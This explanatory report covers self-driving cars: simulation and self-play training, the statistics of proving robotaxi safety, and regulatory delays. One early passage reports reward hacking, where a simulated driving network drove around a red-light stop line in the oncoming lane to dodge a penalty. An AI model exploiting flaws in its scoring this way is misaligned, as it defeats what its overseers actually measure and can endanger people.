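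Simulators can also misrepresent how a car moves. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed Apple's approach using a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to run a real car. Their early simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. When they moved the trained networks to CARLA, where steering and acceleration work differently, the cars made no meaningful progress. The researchers solved this by randomly varying how strongly the cars responded to the controls during training. This was only a move between simulators, and a real car would add worn tyres, wet roads and brake delays.

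Even after these changes, the best Tartu network scored 30 on the CARLA test routes, compared with 93 for Apple's. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Tartu networks were a tenth of the size and Apple had trained on versions of CARLA's own maps. But some failures came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations reviewed, the car had driven around the line in the oncoming lane.

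Human behaviour may be the hardest part to simulate. Driving depends on shared conventions, such as who goes first at a narrow gap. In self-play, copies of one network learn by driving with each other, and they can settle on conventions that no human follows. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence as one of the main challenges in using self-play on real roads.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained a small network through self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a simple reward for reaching its destination without crashing or leaving the road. It collided in 1% of nine-second test scenes when all the other drivers were copies of itself, and in 2.7% when they were replays of recorded road users. Some of the increase comes from replayed vehicles that could not react, but the network was at fault in most of these collisions (2.1% of scenes).

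The researchers then added 30 minutes of recorded driving, enough for about 200 scenes. They trained a second network to imitate those recordings and penalised the self-play network for straying too far from what the imitator would do. At-fault collisions fell to 0.7% of scenes. A network that relied mainly on imitation had them in 1.6% of scenes, despite training on 52 days of recordings. If this result holds on real roads, a developer might need only a little human driving data, mostly to teach its software local driving customs.

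But the overall gain was small. The network trained with 30 minutes of recordings left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for the network trained without human data. It completed 96.8% of scenes without a collision or leaving the road, almost the same as the 96.7% without human data. With three hours of recordings, the figure was 97.3%. An at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes also works out to about one every 20 minutes, which is far too many for a real car.

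The last cause is situations that nobody thought to include. Researchers can't measure this directly because they don't know what is missing, so they can only compare simulators. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists things that Apple's simulator left out, including construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. The paper's own simulator, built at the software company Applied Intuition, adds all of these to maps of real streets. It probably leaves out other things that will seem just as obvious once a car encounters them on the road.

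Waymo's experience suggests that better simulators alone do not solve this problem. By February 2026 its software had driven billions of virtual miles and the company could simulate a tornado, yet its cars drove into closed construction zones that spring. Waymo probably either didn't choose the right situations to simulate or didn't check the results carefully enough.

None of these studies measured the whole gap by having the same software drive the same routes in simulation and on the road, then comparing how often it failed. The developer Waabi says it has made a comparison of this kind and, according to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, claims that its virtual and real trucks now match almost exactly. Such a comparison would be the most useful kind of evidence, but Waabi's business depends on the claim. Close agreement on ordinary stretches of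 motorway would also be weak evidence of agreement in rare emergencies.

### Has a company gone driverless mainly through simulation?

Waabi has relied on simulation more than any other self-driving company. Raquel Urtasun, who had led Uber's self-driving research, founded it in 2021 to develop driverless trucks mostly inside a simulator called Waabi World. Waabi has run real trucks in Texas since 2023, but says it uses road tests mainly as a final check that the software works.

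In August 2025, Waabi planned to launch fully driverless trucks by the end of the year (Waabi, 2025). Waabi's *From closed course to public roads the path to driverless* reports that the company completed runs with nobody on board on a closed course that October, and gives public roads as the next step. In 2026 its trucks between Dallas and Houston still carried a human observer, according to Raptor Group's *Waabi scales autonomous driving beyond highways with AI-powered trucks*. Waabi's press page lists an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* headline about a "driverless 18-wheeler", but journalists often use the word for trucks that still have someone in the cab.

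So Waabi is not yet a clear example of a company that replaced road miles with simulation. If its trucks start driving on public roads with no one on board, the number of road miles they drove first will matter as much as the date. A few hundred thousand would be strong evidence that simulation can replace most of the driving Waymo did, while ten million would suggest that it can't, or at least that Waabi didn't trust it to. Trucks on a fixed motorway route face fewer pedestrians and awkward junctions than robotaxis do, so success there would be only partial evidence about city driving.

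Other developers have started to use self-play in real vehicles. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as part of the training for the company's autonomous trucks. Xiaomi put its teacher network in a small fleet of cars and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. The researchers used self-play for this version because they expected it to produce more natural interactions with human drivers. The network had never imitated a human driver, but it relied on other software in the car to detect surrounding vehicles. Xiaomi also built the training scenes from its own road recordings and added typical sensing errors to prepare the network for real traffic.

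*DriveZero* does not report how far these cars drove or how often a person had to take over. The demonstration therefore shows only that a network trained this way can drive in real traffic, which Apple's experiment had not shown.

By 2018, Waymo had driven far more miles in simulation than on real roads, so by mileage alone it reached driverless service mainly through simulation. Yet it kept paying test drivers to supervise its cars, which suggests that road driving provided something its simulator at the time could not.

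### What simulation could do in 2026, and in 2015

Simulation has made the most progress in supplying training data. It can now provide most of the practice a planning network needs, very cheaply. For sensing, a developer still needs real recordings to train the software and to build a realistic simulator, but those recordings can come from human-driven cars or even strangers' dashcams.

| Role of road miles | What simulation could do in 2026 | What it could do in 2015 |
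|---|---|---|
| Supplying training data | Most of the practice in planning, and some sensor data | A little practice in planning, almost no realistic sensor data |
| Revealing unforeseen situations | Variations on known hazards, and surprises that arise when many cars interact | Variations on recorded or hand-built scenes |
| Proving safety | Supporting evidence, if real driving has shown that the simulator is accurate | Weak supporting evidence |
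| Earning permission to expand | Help only if officials and the public trust it | Very little |

Simulation can reveal some situations that engineers did not foresee, as long as the simulator models what causes them. Gigaflow's worlds could hold enough vehicles to reproduce Waymo's honking parking lot, but someone would have had to add horns to the simulator. Simulation therefore remains a supplement to real driving for finding unforeseen situations.

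The answer for 2015 is quite different, though computing power probably wasn't the main obstacle. Apple's training run took 1,900 GPU-hours on chips that went on sale in 2020. If a chip from 2015 had been 50 times slower at this work, the same run would have needed about 400 of them for ten days. Google could have afforded that, given that Google's DeepMind used more than ten times as many specialised chips to train AlphaZero in 2017.

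A bigger problem was that the methods did not exist in 2015. Apple, Xiaomi and the Tartu researchers all used proximal policy optimization, a learning algorithm from 2017. CARLA, whose maps Apple borrowed, also dates from 2017, as does the kind of network Apple used to handle a changing number of nearby vehicles. The techniques for running thousands of simulated worlds on one GPU are mostly from 2021 or later. A team in 2015 might have invented all this itself, but it would have been attempting self-play in traffic before anyone had used self-play to master Go or chess from scratch.

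If Google's engineers had managed it anyway, they would have had a good planner that needed accurate information about everything around the car. Google's lidar and detailed maps could have supplied much of that, so the planner might have been quite useful and could have spared the team some years of writing driving rules by hand. But the car would still have needed to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights reliably, and no simulator in 2015 could generate sensor data realistic enough to teach it. Early world models for driving, such as GAIA-1 from the British company Wayve, appeared only in 2023.

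Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that driving could not easily be simulated during most of the years they describe, but this was partly because of the methods available at the time. Researchers refined self-play in board games and video games, and Waymo built its world model on a general video generator. Some of the two decades was spent waiting for these inventions, which more driving would not have brought sooner.

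## How many miles does it take to prove that a driverless car is safe?

Developers have to show that their cars crash less often than human drivers do, however they train the software. The most direct way is to let the cars drive and count the crashes. The number of miles needed depends mostly on how rare the crashes are. Less than a million miles can be enough for crashes that cause any injury, but fatal crashes take at least hundreds of millions of miles.

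### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe, as measured by deaths. At the time, Google's whole test fleet consisted of 55 cars.

Crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. If a driverless fleet has exactly this death rate, λ, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. After 64 million miles the chance is still 50%, so a record of no deaths over that distance is weak evidence that the fleet is as safe as human drivers. The chance falls to 5% when *n* = ln(20)/λ, or about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving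 day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Even a very safe fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, if only because someone else drives into one of its cars. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, two deaths to 580 million and three to 710 million.

Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below some limit. If a fleet's crashes kill *x* people, chance alone will typically shift that count by about √*x*. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires 1.96/√*x* to be no more than 0.2, so *x* must be at least 96. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

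Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is better than human drivers. Their formula is

*n* = λ<sub>a</sub> × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ<sub>h</sub> − λ<sub>a</sub>)]<sup>2</sup>

where λ<sub>h</sub> is the human rate and λ<sub>a</sub> is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly passing an unsafe fleet to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a safer fleet an 80% chance of passing. The difference between the two rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need 11 billion miles, and one with 5% fewer would need 215 billion.

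| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

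Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety simply by driving, which was clearly right for the fleets of 2016. Fleets are much larger now, and Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. The 11 billion miles are also needed only to show a modest improvement over human drivers. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 580 million miles would give it a better than 85% chance of showing that it was safer.

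### Serious injuries settle the question sooner

Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show that it causes fewer of them. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Chance could have affected such a small count, but the 95% range for the reduction still runs from about 85% to 99%.

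The human benchmark of 58 serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles works out to about 0.21 per million miles. Dividing ln(20) by that rate gives 14 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive on these streets without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers in this respect. Waymo now drives that far in about three and a half weeks. A shorter record is much weaker evidence, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 65% chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

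Waymo's figures for the end of December 2025 imply three serious-injury crashes over 171 million miles, compared with 38 expected for human drivers. Its March 2026 figures imply three over 220.6 million miles, compared with 48. The fleet therefore drove about 50 million more miles without another confirmed serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about 10.

Delays in getting police reports may explain part of this. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms the injury, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) found four Waymo reports labelled as serious with hospitalisation in federal crash data for June 2025 to July 2026. If all four belonged in the count and none was already there, the total would be seven, still 88% below the benchmark.

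The total will probably rise anyway. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved across the road and struck a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In November a driver in Phoenix suffered life-threatening injuries after running into a Waymo stopped at a junction, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it will add both to the total if police reports confirm the injuries.

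The 14-million-mile figure is also an average of very different cities.

| Area | Human benchmark (serious-injury crashes per million miles) | Crash-free miles needed | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.39 | 8 million | 82 million | 2 |
| Atlanta | 0.22 | 14 million | 9 million | 0 |
| Austin | 0.17 | 18 million | 21 million | 0 |
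| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 20 million | 67 million | 0 |
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 30 million | 92 million | 1 |

Human drivers have nearly four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a fleet in Phoenix has to drive nearly four times as far to prove the same thing. The driverless fleet's clean record in Atlanta doesn't yet prove that it is safer than human drivers there, because a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of matching it.

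### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

These results depend on the human benchmark as much as on Waymo's own crashes. Waymo builds the benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a separate comparison. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This raises the benchmark if Waymo drives mainly in dense districts, where people crash more often.

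The United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts every crash that any of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

People also fail to report many crashes, whereas federal rules require robotaxi companies to report even minor ones. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and raises the human injury rate to compensate. With this correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, a reduction of 82%. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction still 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

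Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Neither side of the comparison includes much driving in snow. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed by stopping awkwardly. Police records leave out untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is consistent, but neither side's figures include this kind of harm.

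### Published studies and their critics

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes their study of the first 7.1 million miles, which found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with an injury. A later paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at junctions.

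Insurance claims can be used to check safety without relying on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, so Waymo's newer cars explain little of the difference.

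The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

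The two analyses give very different results for San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found a crash rate 35% lower than human drivers' there and 76% lower in Phoenix, while Waymo's current figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The figures cover different periods, and the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS result for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The gap is even wider in Austin, where the IIHS found a rate 4% higher than for human drivers and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. But Waymo had barely started there by the end of 2024, so the IIHS had only a small sample.

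Under-reporting probably makes the 68% too low. For Waymo, Teoh and colleagues counted crashes that should have been reported, but for human drivers they counted only crashes that were reported. Around half of human crashes go unreported, so correcting for this by doubling the human rate would raise the 68% to 84%, although some of the unreported crashes were too minor to belong in the comparison.

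The judgements about which crashes were reportable could also overstate the reduction. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar standard and classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would fall to about 60%. The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and Jang found that they often omit relevant facts. The model classed 17.9% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because their descriptions didn't mention the airbag.

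Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) notes that 31 of the 64 driverless crashes involved an unoccupied Waymo. Among the more severe crashes in Jang's data, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with people in them, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap.

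That weakens Waymo's results less than it seems to, because Jang measured how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. If every Waymo crash were as likely to cause an injury as Jang's crashes with occupied cars, Waymo's total would rise from 183 injury crashes to about 285. Human drivers would have had about 1,024, so the reduction would fall from 82% to 72%. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. Empty cars prevent some injuries, but they don't explain most of the difference.

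Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. This is evidence against the idea, which some people suspect is true, that robotaxis brake oddly and cause other drivers to run into them. In Jang's severe rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as the driverless car hit the vehicle in front. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions and 15 were collisions at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. Better Waymo software may therefore do little to prevent many of the remaining crashes.

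Streetsblog also objects that human driving is far too low a standard. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is irrelevant to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver. Waymo replies that its cars are replacing the current mix of drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both are right, because Waymo's data show that its service makes the roads safer than they are now, but not that its cars drive better than a careful person.

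### The record on deaths

Waymo's driverless cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by August 2026, according to Reyes's tally. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed to turn, and another car then struck the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025). In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into the opposite lane, where he and a Waymo collided, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo said its car was going about 5 miles an hour.

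Waymo had two fatal crashes in its 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Leaving out crashes in which Waymo's car did nothing wrong would bring that count to zero, but the comparison would be unfair because the human rate includes deaths in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over the same distance. That difference is far too small to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

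The national rate isn't quite the right comparison either. It counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which makes human drivers look better, because a two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles. It also includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't drive, which makes human drivers look worse. The rate has also varied since 2014, between roughly 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the requirement for a fleet with no deaths would fall from 275 million miles to 214 million.

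Waymo has already had three fatal crashes, so it would need about 710 million miles without another to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard. At the fleet's pace in early 2026, that would take until roughly the summer of 2028. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The reduction in serious injuries is encouraging, because speeding and inattention cause both serious-injury and fatal crashes. But a fleet could in principle have very few ordinary crashes and an occasional catastrophic one, and only the record on deaths could rule that out.

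### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla has to report its robotaxi crashes to the same federal regulator, but those reports so far show very little about how safe the cars are. Reyes found only one death, the one in Tempe, in the regulator's file of automated driving crashes for June 2025 to July 2026. If the file is complete, Tesla's robotaxis had no fatal crash in their first 13 months. They had carried customers for about 2.5 million miles, and even average human drivers would have had a 97% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

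By the end of September 2026, Tesla had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles. At the benchmark crash rate for Austin, an average human driver would have a 71% chance of covering that distance without a serious-injury crash. A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence of safety, and one such crash could easily be bad luck. Less serious injuries would be more informative, because at Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had six or seven over the same distance.

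Researchers lack the data to make that comparison. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and the IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage in the detail researchers need. Tesla occasionally announces company-wide totals, but nobody can choose the right benchmark without knowing how many of those miles it drove in each city. The IIHS study doesn't cover Tesla's service, which began after the study ended.

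The crash records also cover different kinds of driving. For most of Tesla's robotaxi miles up to July 2026, an employee in the car could step in, so the crash record for those trips, like the one for customers' supervised driving, reflects both the software and the person supervising it. The driverless cars keep mostly to slow, easy routes, where human drivers would also have fewer crashes than the city average.

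Even identifying the driverless crashes is difficult, because companies report them differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver in its federal reports, while Cruise entered a remote operator for the same kind of trip. A search for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 would have returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. The IIHS has asked the regulator to require standard mileage reports, which would make it much easier to compare companies.

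### Having the ability and proving it

If Waymo had frozen its software on the day it opened in Phoenix and then driven 275 million miles, people would have learned how well the car drove, but it would have driven no better at the end than at the beginning.

Before its 2020 launch, Waymo had driven about 65,000 driverless miles, too few to show whether its cars were safer than human drivers. At the crash rates in today's Phoenix benchmark, an average human driver would have a better than 99% chance of covering that distance without a serious-injury crash, and an 88% chance of covering it without any injury crash. Waymo must therefore have relied on other evidence to judge whether its cars were safer.

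Waymo had passed 14 million driverless miles by the middle of 2024, more than three years after opening in Phoenix. It collected the proof of safety by running the service, so collecting it can't have delayed the launch. It may have delayed the expansion, if Waymo or its regulators wanted a good record before allowing more cars. The early studies suggest that the software was already good at launch, although Waymo changed it so often that nobody can say exactly how good the 2020 version was.

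Proof of safety depends on deployment more clearly than ability does. A company needs many cars on public roads to measure how often rare crashes happen, but it is hard to justify deploying that many before the rate is known. Companies usually start with a small fleet, check the common kinds of crash, and add cars as the evidence improves. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same gradual growth, but the reason they give for it is ability rather than proof.

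A crash that counts against Waymo's safety record also gives its engineers something to fix. Each fix makes the older miles less relevant to the current version's safety. Waymo still combines all its versions in one total because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it points out that most of the miles are recent. This is reasonable, but it assumes that new versions are at least as safe as old ones, which the total can't show for a version released last week.

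### Can other evidence replace the miles?

For a new version, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough to drive without a human. The safety case lists the hazards, sets a standard for each one and gives the evidence that the car meets it. Waymo completes the safety case before release and uses the crash record afterwards to check that the process works.

A safety case can reduce the number of miles needed because people already know something about the car from the start. A researcher raises this point as an objection to Kalra and Paddock's approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions first, so he and his colleagues ask how much driving adds to the confidence that people already had.

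Suppose, as an invented example, that a car causes either a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers or twice as many, and engineers think the two are equally likely. They would need about 142 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the car is the safer kind. If their earlier work had justified 90% confidence at the start, they would need only 36 million. The lower figure holds only if the 90% is justified, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to overestimate it.

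Simulation can provide some of that earlier confidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. No company could repeat those situations on real roads, and a fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to encounter them by chance.

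But humans had caused all of those crashes, so the study couldn't include fatal mistakes that only a machine would make. Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed construction zones shows that its software does make unusual mistakes. A developer can partly check its simulator by comparing the predicted rate of minor crashes with the actual rate over a few million real miles. Checking a prediction about deaths in the same way would require driving the distances that the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

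## How much of the delay came from regulation and cost?

A company with a safe driverless car still needs permission to run it and money to build a fleet. California has some of the strictest rules in the United States, and waiting for approvals there has delayed Waymo by months at a time, while getting the software ready took years. Cost probably did little to delay the first driverless rides, but it affected which companies stayed in the business and how fast their services grew.

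### Getting permission in California

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Federal officials don't approve driving software before it goes on the road, but they can investigate faults and press for a recall afterwards.

Those standards assume a human driver, so a carmaker has needed an exemption to leave out required controls. For years, an exemption covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo avoided needing one by fitting its equipment to ordinary cars. General Motors asked for an exemption in 2022 for the Origin, a Cruise vehicle with no steering wheel, and shelved the vehicle in 2024 while still waiting for a decision. That barrier has since weakened. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was in service in some US cities by November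 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

California divides its oversight between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car is safe enough for public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the service to the public. A company that wants to charge for rides also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and other hired cars.

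CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how the commission and the DMV divide oversight. The DMV assesses driving ability, while the commission reviews a passenger safety plan, including how riders find the right car, how they reach staff, and what happens if someone hostile approaches. To serve a new area, a company first asks the DMV to extend its operating domain and then sends the commission an updated plan.

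California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy a car. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles for each stage. Companies must also prepare a safety case.

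These minimums make road miles a legal requirement however good the software is, but the number required for cars is small. Ten cars driving 200 miles a day would complete the 50,000 miles for a stage in 25 days, and Waymo's whole fleet covers that distance in about two hours. Waymo had driven a hundred times the combined minimum before it offered customers their first driverless rides.

A test of 50,000 miles can't prove much about safety, since even the 65,000 driverless miles before Waymo's Phoenix launch were too few. The 50,000-mile requirement mainly stops a company from skipping a testing stage. The minimum for trucks is a more serious burden, since ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would need nearly seven months to complete both stages.

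The new rules also require companies to report much more than before, including system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck and miles driven. Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area within two minutes. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or the weather its cars drive in without revoking its permit. It can also revoke the permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk". *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules don't define this term.

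Some older requirements don't suit driverless cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed an exemption from a 19-point vehicle inspection because its cars have no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, would make such exemptions unnecessary. It describes the existing process as a burden on the commission's staff.

### How long the second approval took

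The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) publishes enough dates to measure its part of the delay. The table combines dates from its letters to Waymo and its *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

| Request | Filed with the commission | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's first paid driverless service | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
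| Waymo's first paid driverless service | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Waymo in Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo in San José and nearby | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo in San Diego, Sacramento and other areas | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Opposition doesn't explain the differences in approval time. CPUC (2024) approved the 2024 expansion in 42 days, although Los Angeles's transport department, San Mateo County and three other bodies protested against it. Nobody protested against the next expansion, which CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) approved in 54 days.

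The 2026 approval took much longer. The DMV cleared the new areas on 21 November 2025, and the commission approved them 266 days later. Waymo took 68 days to file, compared with eight or nine days on the previous two occasions. The commission's staff then waited 93 days before asking for more information, got an answer in two weeks, and took another 91 days to decide. The staff had asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it looks after riders during a disruption such as a power cut. The first question is unrelated to driving ability, and the second is largely about staffing and communication.

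This gives some support to R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece that calls the state notorious for slow permitting. But slow approval delays a service only if the company is otherwise ready. In November 2025 Waymo planned to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The service started on 1 September, 18 days after the approval. If "mid-2026" meant June, the commission delayed it by two or three months at most.

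Even that estimate may be too high, because Waymo was no faster in a city where it needed fewer approvals. It began driverless testing in Tampa and San Diego at about the same time and opened in both on the same day, although Florida has allowed driverless cars since 2019 without a comparable second approval. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, since Waymo may have planned the launches together or held San Diego back because it expected a long wait.

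Waymo wasn't ready to operate in other areas when permission came. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in August the company was still checking its technology in Sacramento and planned to expand gradually. The wait may have mattered more for the Ojai, Waymo's new purpose-designed robotaxi, because the same decision covered paid rides in it throughout California. Waymo designed the Ojai's equipment to cost less than that on its older cars, so delaying the Ojai could have slowed growth even where the company already had permission.

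The commission's letters don't give the dates of Waymo's applications to the DMV, so these figures leave out the DMV's review, which came first. The total delay from regulation was therefore longer than the table shows.

### Arizona, Texas and China

Regulation was probably not the main obstacle, because driverless services were slow to arrive even where there were few rules. Arizona's governor welcomed self-driving cars by executive order in 2015, and the state didn't require a special permit. But Waymo kept a person behind the wheel there until November 2017 and didn't open its driverless service to the public for almost three more years.

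Texas is an even better test. In 2017 it passed a law that let cars drive with nobody inside and stopped its cities from adding their own rules. The first driverless robotaxi rides there began only in late 2022, when Cruise started in Austin. For five years, almost nothing in the law prevented such a service, but no company was ready to run one. Companies might have been ready sooner if they had focused on Texas, but they could also have brought in a system that worked elsewhere.

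Waymo began offering paid driverless rides in San Francisco 34 months after it did in Phoenix. Regulation can account for only part of that gap. California had no way to authorise such rides until November 2020, a month after the Phoenix launch, but Waymo didn't take its safety drivers out in San Francisco until early 2022. The state's utilities commission approved paid rides about 17 months later, after an eight-month review. In Arizona, where no regulator held it up, Waymo had taken longer than 17 months to get from its first driverless tests to its first public riders. The software was more mature by 2022, so San Francisco would probably have opened somewhat sooner if Waymo hadn't needed the approvals.

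China's experience also suggests that technology held back self-driving cars more than regulation did. In August 2022, the Chinese search company Baidu began charging for rides with no human driver in the car, in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. It ran only five cars in each city, during the day. Chinese officials had made self-driving a national priority and local governments competed to host it, yet the service came almost two years after Waymo's in Phoenix. Baidu also started later and could learn from American companies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of policy from the effect of the American head start. Still, Baidu's later launch makes it hard to blame American regulation for the date of the first service.

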